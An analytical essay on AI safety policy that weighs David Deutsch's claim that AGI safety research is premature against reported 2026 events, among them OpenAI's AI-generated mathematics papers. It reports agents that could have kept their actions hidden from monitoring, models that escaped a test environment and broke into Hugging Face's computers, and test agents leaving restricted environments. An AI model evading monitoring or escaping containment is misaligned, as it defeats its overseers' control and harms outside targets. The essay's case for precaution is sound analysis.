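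Outsiders also have trouble confirming the repairs. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. thezvi says companies have not given the embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A company that alone decides when to end its pause is judging its own work, and it loses money every day it waits.

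On balance, AI companies have shown that they can correct mistakes that do limited damage, though they mostly start after the damage is done. Engineers made railways and aircraft safer the same way. Correcting mistakes afterwards was tolerable in July because, as Amodei says, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a more capable group of models, behaving equally badly, could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

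That forecast may be wrong. If it is right, a private test of a new model would no longer be a small pilot, because a model that can escape from its test can do as much harm as one that its developer has released. Developers would then need isolation and monitoring in place before they trained the model, because a pause afterwards might come too late.

Anthropic's November delay is more encouraging than the summer's pauses because the company began it before anything had gone wrong. It is also much harder to judge, because if the next model behaves well, nobody will know whether the six-week delay was the reason. Following Popper's advice to reformers, the company should state beforehand what it expects the delay to achieve and let someone else compare that with the results in January.

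Six weeks may be long enough for engineers to repair software, but it is very little time for a legislature to act. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Laws could bind companies that have not volunteered to slow down and require outside checks on those that have. But if legislators take years to pass such laws, voluntary delays of a few weeks will do little to help them catch up.

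## Whether general intelligence still needs a missing breakthrough

Amodei wants governments to act soon because he expects AI to become much more dangerous within a year. Deutsch also expects today's AI to keep improving, but he doesn't think any amount of improvement will turn it into an AGI. He thinks someone must first discover how people create new explanations, and he considers research on AGI safety premature until then.

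### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out much of the argument in "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He first argued that AGI must be possible. A brain is a physical object, and the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as we like. So some program would do what a brain does, but nobody knew how to write it. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by 2000 people would routinely talk about thinking machines. Deutsch thought that in 2012 nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

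His explanation of this failure, including some points he added later, is roughly as follows.

1. People differ from everything else we know of because they create new explanations, which they do by conjecture and criticism.
2. Nobody knows how to write a program that does this.
3. Developers improve AI by choosing a goal and making the program better at reaching it.
4. People have no fixed goal of this kind, because they invent goals and revise them as they learn.
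5. So making AI better at reaching its goals brings nobody closer to an AGI.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) illustrates steps 3 and 4 with chess. A chess program searches possible continuations for one that wins, and programmers have improved such programs by limiting the search to promising lines. An AGI could play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, invent a different game or refuse to play. The chess program plays well because its designers excluded those options. Accordingly, the summary of one of his talks in *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence) includes the point that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

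Step 5 does not quite follow, because training for a narrow purpose can produce abilities that go far beyond it. In Deutsch's own account of human origins, for example, creativity evolved because it helped people to copy their elders. Someone who sees another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and put kindling in it can copy this properly only by guessing what it is for. People used their creativity for little else for hundreds of thousands of years, and began using it regularly to invent things only much later. Developers also train language models largely to imitate human writing, so if selection for imitation produced creativity once, it might do so again.

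Deutsch has a good reply, which concerns how many examples a learner needs. In 2025, on Strange Loop, a podcast by the company Sana, Gustav Söderström of Spotify suggested that a learner who understands the explanation of a behaviour needs only a few examples of it, and Deutsch agreed. Language models need enormous amounts of text, as one would expect of systems that learn without understanding. But a trained model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples, so this evidence only partly supports him.

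### Creativity, obedience and personhood

In 2023, Deutsch told Pinker that a creative machine could not also be obedient, because nobody can say in advance what knowledge a problem will require. If engineers in 1900 had built a machine to find new sources of electricity but made it incapable of thinking about uranium, it could never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted this point about knowledge but asked why it should apply to goals, which he considers separate from intelligence.

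Deutsch answered that a machine looking for electricity would have to choose between steam, batteries and sunlight, and that it would need values to guide the choice and the ability to change them. This only partly answers Pinker. An engineer can give up on steam and try sunlight while still working for the electricity company. To show that obedience and creativity are incompatible, Deutsch must also show that the overall aim cannot stay fixed. He believes that aims are ideas like any others and may be mistaken. For example, people who ask for more electricity may really need better insulation, and a machine that could not question the request would miss this. But it could still be creative about electricity, just as a composer who cares only about music can write great symphonies, so a fixed aim may limit creativity without destroying it.

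Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is less reassuring than he makes it sound. If the two are separate, a brilliant machine might not want freedom, but it might not care whether people live or die either. Pinker prefers to build AI as a tool that serves human needs, which requires developers to know how to give a machine the goals they intend.

Deutsch also argues that counting AGIs as people would have legal consequences. Taking away the computer an AGI was running on would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. If someone made a billion copies of an AGI, a court would have to decide whether each copy had a vote. An AGI would own its computer, so somebody would have to pay for a separate computer for each copy. A court could also fine an AGI that broke the law.

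He denies that AGIs would be to people as people are to insects. He regards the brain as a general-purpose computer, so he thinks people could think anything an AGI could, given enough speed and memory. He says technology can supply these to both people and AGIs.

Interviewing Deutsch for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host questioned whether anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of a brain. He pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Speed is the more serious problem. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a person with a pencil who does one operation a second would need about 30 million years to match one second of its work. Deutsch replies that people can use the same chips. They can, but an AGI would do all its thinking on them, while people would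 still have to read the results and think about them at the speed of a brain. So even if people can think the same thoughts as an AGI, they may think them far too late to matter.

### The exchange with Altman

On 24 September 2025 Altman visited the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters to collect an award. TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* recounts that his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

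Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman asking Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory reconciling general relativity with quantum mechanics. The model could also explain how it had found the answer, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen to work on them. Its answers would still look like the output of a language model, but the theory would be right. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

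The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He thinks we know that people are intelligent because we can tell the story of how they came to care about a problem, and that this story matters as much as the theory they produce. On this view, a program that solved quantum gravity on request would give less evidence of intelligence than one that noticed the problem itself.

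Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. Deutsch could reply that a person who created such a theory could learn other things, even if she had not yet done so. A better objection is that a model trained on human writing could make up a convincing story afterwards about how it reached its theory. People do this too, but developers can record what a model computes and compare its story with the record.

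Deutsch still does not expect AGI soon. He said on Strange Loop that language models are going "in a great direction" and that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them, but that this direction is "almost the opposite" of AGI. In December 2025 he told The Spectator Australia that AI researchers are "nowhere near" AGI, and compared people who see human thinking in language models to people who see it in their pets.

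### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The best evidence against Deutsch since then comes from mathematics. He thinks mathematicians create knowledge in the same way as everyone else, and he told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that a mathematical discovery is a conjecture about what must be true. So he cannot dismiss new mathematics as mere calculation.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to unsolved problems because its existing mathematical tests had become too easy. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One exception is a result about the Riemann zeta function, which a person also edited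 for readability.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

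OpenAI also announced answers to several famous problems. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little space an infinitely thin needle can sweep out as it turns. The Exponential Time Hypothesis proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, and OpenAI says its model has disproved it. Yang–Mills theory underlies much of particle physics, but mathematicians have wanted a proof that it exists in a mathematically consistent form. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the state of these claims in the autumn.

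| Claim and date in 2026 | What OpenAI released | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | A paper and a Lean proof | The Lean proof does not match the paper |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | The manuscripts, and Lean proofs of many results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised by the following days |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time, 26 October | The model's output | Experts have begun to study it |
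| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, 26 October | The claim, but not the 1,147-page proof | Five physicists want to be convinced before releasing it |

Lean shows that a proof has no gaps, but someone still has to check that it proves what the paper claims. Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, led the team that found the Navier–Stokes mismatch. He believes the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies.

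International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, and that the independent mathematicians who advised it on the release have not endorsed the findings. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without the prompts and the failures, outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had or what kinds of problems it still fails to solve.

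One of Deutsch's followers claims in *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* that language models only remix what is in their training data. Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the rest will be hard to explain as repetition. Computer scientists had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so if the disproof survives, the model did not get it by repeating what experts believed. Saying that the model recombined old ideas would not rescue the claim, since human mathematicians also start from old ideas. Deutsch himself told Naval that "just" is the only false word in "creativity is just mixing things together".

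Deutsch has better replies. People, rather than the model, decided which problems were worth working on. A proof, like a chess game, has a fixed, checkable goal, and he expects AI to be good at reaching such goals. A proof can also establish that something is true without explaining why. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

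The first of these replies may not hold for long. Some of the questions were very specific or went against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model has done part of what Deutsch considers distinctively human, though a program that produces questions in bulk may not care about any of them.

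### Can a machine fail the test?

Deutsch thinks a program can produce new output without being creative. When Pinker praised a poem about electrons that ChatGPT had written, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He also thinks a true AGI might refuse to show what it can do. On his account, prehistoric people had full human creativity but invented almost nothing for thousands of generations. So an AGI might fail every test, even though a program that is not an AGI might pass most of them.

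When Joel Hellermark, Sana's chief executive, asked what would be a sign of AGI, Deutsch said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, explaining why a program with certain properties would have it, and not anything in the machine itself. He may be right that AGI will come about this way. But if only a published theory counts as progress, nothing a machine does can show that he was mistaken about its progress. Popper objected to Adler's psychology because no human behaviour could count against it, and Deutsch's followers should worry that the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI has the same fault.

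His agreement with Altman is better because it lets a machine refute him. He said in advance that he would change his mind if a language model produced a theory of quantum gravity with a genuine story behind it. But no human has passed this test, so a model could become almost as good at research as the best physicists without passing it, and people who waited for a pass would have no warning.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed what he calls the Einstein test, which is whether an AI with only the evidence Einstein had could rediscover relativity (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*). In June 2026 the expected answer was "probably not". Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1905 and see what it proposed. Because they already know the right answer, they would not have to wait for physicists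 to settle a new theory. To satisfy Deutsch, they should also not tell the model which problem to work on, because Einstein had to see that the speed of light was a problem before he could solve it.

The test would still be hard to run fairly. There is much less text from before 1905 than companies now use for training, so a model might fail because it had too little training data, not because it lacked creativity. Researchers might also unintentionally give hints, because they know which of the old papers turned out to matter. A failure would not show much, but a clear success without hints would be strong evidence against Deutsch's view of language models. His followers could say now whether they would accept it.

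Deutsch's claim that language models cannot create new knowledge now looks much weaker than it did in 2025. His claim that they do not choose their own problems has held up better, though OpenAI's silence leaves some doubt.

### Does "premature" follow?

Even if Deutsch is right that AGI needs an idea nobody has had, a Popperian cannot know that the idea is far away, because nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. This weakens the reassurance offered by the follower quoted earlier, who infers that AGI "will not sneak up on us". In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch even thinks the answer "cannot be all that difficult", because the relatively few differences between human and ape DNA must explain why people have creativity and apes do not. He concludes that perhaps "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

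In 2025 he wished for theoretical progress that would at least let him estimate whether AGI would come quickly or take a while. He had told Pinker in 2023 that he guessed it would not come for a very long time. That guess is a prophecy by his own distinction between prediction and prophecy, and nobody should base a policy on it.

He could answer that the theory itself would be the warning, and that people could start to prepare once it was published. He told Pinker that it would then be imperative to change some laws, including those about education. This works only if people can prepare before someone turns the theory into a working program. If preparing the laws and safeguards takes ten years and writing the program takes three, people who start when the theory appears will be seven years late, whether it appears in 2027 or 2127. Twelve years passed between Szilard's idea of a chain reaction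 and the first atomic bomb, partly because the Americans had to build huge factories to make the material. Powerful computers already exist, so an AGI might follow its theory much sooner. The discoverers might also keep the theory secret.

AGI might also come without a theory. Chinese doctors inoculated people against smallpox more than three centuries before anyone discovered viruses. Creativity first evolved before anyone existed who could have had a theory of it. Deutsch considers whether developers could produce AGIs by letting simpler programs evolve in a virtual world. He says this would be the most immoral experiment in history, because it would cause vast suffering along the way, but he does not say it is impossible.

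If Deutsch is right about personhood, the risk of creating an AGI without noticing is a reason for precaution. A company that did so might reward the AGI for obedience, run thousands of copies and delete them when it had finished. Deutsch would call this slavery and murder, and he thinks slavery is the most likely route to an AGI disaster. He trusts that we will know an AGI when we see one, but in 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine thought he had seen one in the language model LaMDA. Google disagreed, and Deutsch shares its conclusion about such models. Somebody could make the opposite error and mistake a person for a tool.

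### Starship safety

Walker cited an estimate by Leopold Aschenbrenner that the world had about 300 AI researchers for every AGI safety researcher, and asked Deutsch whether this was the right ratio. Deutsch compared AGI safety research to starship safety research. He said it makes no sense to work on starship safety because nobody knows what technology starships will use or what their drawbacks will be.

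But people can already work out some of the dangers of a starship from what it would have to do. A ship of 1,000 tonnes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would carry as much energy as about 100,000 megatons of TNT, or some 7,000 times the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. Hitting an inhabited planet at that speed would be catastrophic whatever engine the ship used. Similarly, people do not need to know how an AGI thinks to ask who could switch it off, which other computers it could reach or what would happen if somebody copied it.

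Deutsch himself makes proposals about the safety of a machine nobody knows how to build. He argues that AGIs should have rights, that a slave revolt is the main danger, that courts could fine AGIs and that voting laws would need to change. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, but that people can still argue about it. Other people may then argue for different safeguards. His objection is fair when applied to detailed methods for controlling a particular kind of mind, which may prove useless if AGIs work differently, but not when applied to all work on AGI safety.

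Such work also occupied few people at Aschenbrenner's ratio. If every AGI safety researcher had moved to ordinary AI research, the number of ordinary researchers would have risen by about a third of one per cent. Being less unprepared is worth diverting so few people. Deutsch might object mainly that research on making AGIs obey could help bring about the slavery he fears. This is a reason to study other safeguards too, including the rights and education he recommends.

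### Harm without creativity

Deutsch's followers can be right about creativity and still be wrong about danger, because something can do harm without creating explanations, as a virus does. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to be people in Deutsch's sense to escape a controlled environment and break into another company's computers. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber risk. The rating concerned what the model could do to computer systems, and would have been the same whether or not Astra chose its own problems.

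In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch attributes all existential dangers from the growth of knowledge to weapons in the hands of civilization's enemies. The July attack does not fit this description well, because the models' own developer was testing them and they attacked targets that nobody had chosen. So AI can be dangerous without being a hostile person or a weapon that a hostile person controls.

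Deutsch thinks that narrow systems are poor at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. This gives people some protection, since it is a reason to expect a runaway system to get stuck eventually. But the agents that OpenAI used to test its defences that autumn found several ways out of their restricted environments, and a system could disable a power grid before it got stuck. Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try likewise depends on what an AI can do, not on whether it is a person.

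Pinker and Deutsch reply that ordinary engineering covers such cases. Pinker thinks every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. Designers give a car brakes because stopping when the driver wants is part of what a car is for, not as an added safety measure. Likewise, he argues, an AI that harms its users is a bad AI. Deutsch agrees, using driverless cars as his example. The public argues about how safe they must be, perhaps ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers, and engineers then build cars that meet the standard.

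This works well for cars. If human drivers kill one person every 100 million miles, a car ten times safer kills one every billion miles. Engineers could be about 95% confident that a car was that safe after 3 billion miles without a death. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in three years. If the cars were worse than expected, the engineers would find out from a few crashes and could take the cars off the road.

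Nobody can show in this way that an AI will cause a catastrophe less than once in a thousand years. In such cases, as with nuclear power, engineers have to analyse how a machine could fail, add safeguards and satisfy a regulator before they switch it on. Much of what OpenAI did in 2026, including isolating its research computers and proposing safety cases for training, is ordinary engineering of this kind.

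If Deutsch and Pinker rely on ordinary engineering, they cannot also say that precaution is premature, because engineers take precautions before using anything that could fail catastrophically. They can still argue about which systems are dangerous enough to need a safety case, and whether a regulator should demand the same evidence for a chatbot as for a model that can hack into a bank. They can fairly oppose rules based on the assumption that AGI is about to arrive. But a rule about a model's ability to attack computers does not depend on that assumption, and developers can test that ability now.
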